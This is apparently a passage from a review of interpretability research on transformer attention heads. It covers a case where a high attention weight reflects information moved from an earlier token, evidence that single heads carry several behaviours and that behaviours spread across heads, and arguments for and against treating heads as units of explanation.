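In one text, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87. An attention map shows this weight but doesn't explain it. The feature pair that contributed most to the score was an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key at "a".

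The text was about a trip to Zambia and mentioned only one other country, Ivory Coast. "Chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, appeared earlier. Luger and colleagues looked for heads that attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and found one in an earlier layer whose OV circuit writes the Zambian features that the later head reads. The earlier head had moved information about Zambia to "a", where the later head attended to it.

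When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08. With "Lusaka", the capital of Zambia, it was 0.10. We would expect this from a head that gives low scores to members of the same set. But with 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27, so a mismatch between countries explains only part of the 0.87. The researchers also traced the earlier head through its attention and its OV circuit, but didn't report switching it off.

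The case still shows why a high attention weight on a token doesn't prove that the model uses that token. The argument's third premise, that the information at a position is about the token there, can be false. Someone reading the attention map would conclude that "Ivory" depends on an article, but the head was responding to a charity's name.

### Is a head the right unit?

Two findings suggest that heads are the wrong parts to explain. One head can have several behaviours, and several heads can share one behaviour.

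Researchers who inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 small estimated that more than 90% perform at least two tasks. They looked at the ten features each head writes most strongly and found that all ten were related in only 14 heads. One head had features for copying whole numbers and for completing web addresses, and switching it off clearly raised the loss on both. The estimate depends on how broadly one defines a task. The researchers counted a head that tracks many kinds of context as having several tasks, but said it could also count as having one. By a strict count, the answer-selection head would have several too.

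Jermyn and colleagues offer indirect evidence that heads share behaviour. They trained a replacement for an attention layer in an 18-layer model, using 100,000 features. Each feature could move between positions using a learned combination of the original heads' attention weights. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. They consider this moderate evidence. However, features for induction still relied mainly on heads already known to be induction heads.

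Bushnaq and colleagues give a more direct example from their four-layer model, whose weight matrices they split into simple parts. One head in the second layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and by the usual test it is the previous-token head. But the two parts responsible for this attention, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, have weight in several heads. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query part had no visible effect on that attention.

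The same query part, paired with a different key part that responds to punctuation and line breaks, makes many of the same heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text. Some heads do this over short distances and one does it over long ones. A researcher who studied these heads one by one would see several mixed behaviours, even though the parameters contain two fairly simple rules. By contrast, the parts that connect "is" with an earlier "it" or "there" act mostly in one head and less in a second.

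There is also a good case for keeping heads as units. Each head has its own softmax, so giving one token more weight leaves less for the others in that head, and a description that combines heads has to account for several softmaxes. A head is also part of the model itself, so researchers can switch it off exactly. Features from a separate dictionary only approximate the stream, and in the multiple-choice example the approximation errors hid the step that identified 1945 as the right answer.

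Having several behaviours is also less of a problem for a head than for a neuron. A neuron writes in only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its different meanings apart. A head can write in many directions, so, as Luger and colleagues point out, it can put unrelated behaviours in separate ones, and later layers can distinguish them from that head's output alone. Methods that allow each attention feature only one output direction have the drawback of splitting a general behaviour such as copying into many features, one for each kind of content.

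Luger and colleagues suspected that some behaviours can only be understood by looking at several heads together, but knew of no confirmed example in a large language model. Bushnaq and colleagues found something close to one, but in a much smaller model. No one has tested whether large models distribute previous-token behaviour across heads in the same way.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues more generally that a network's own parts are easier to understand than most researchers had thought. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main function when positive and negative activations were counted separately. Some functions that looked unrelated had developed from each other during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". This evidence is about neurons, not attention heads, and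 nobody has shown that the line-width head's three behaviours have a common origin. But it is a reason to follow such heads through training before concluding that their behaviours are unrelated.

For now, researchers use heads to see which positions information moved between, and features or parameter parts to help explain why it moved there. No complete description of an attention layer exists yet in either form. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted its focus from fully explaining networks to research likely to help with AI safety within about 18 months.
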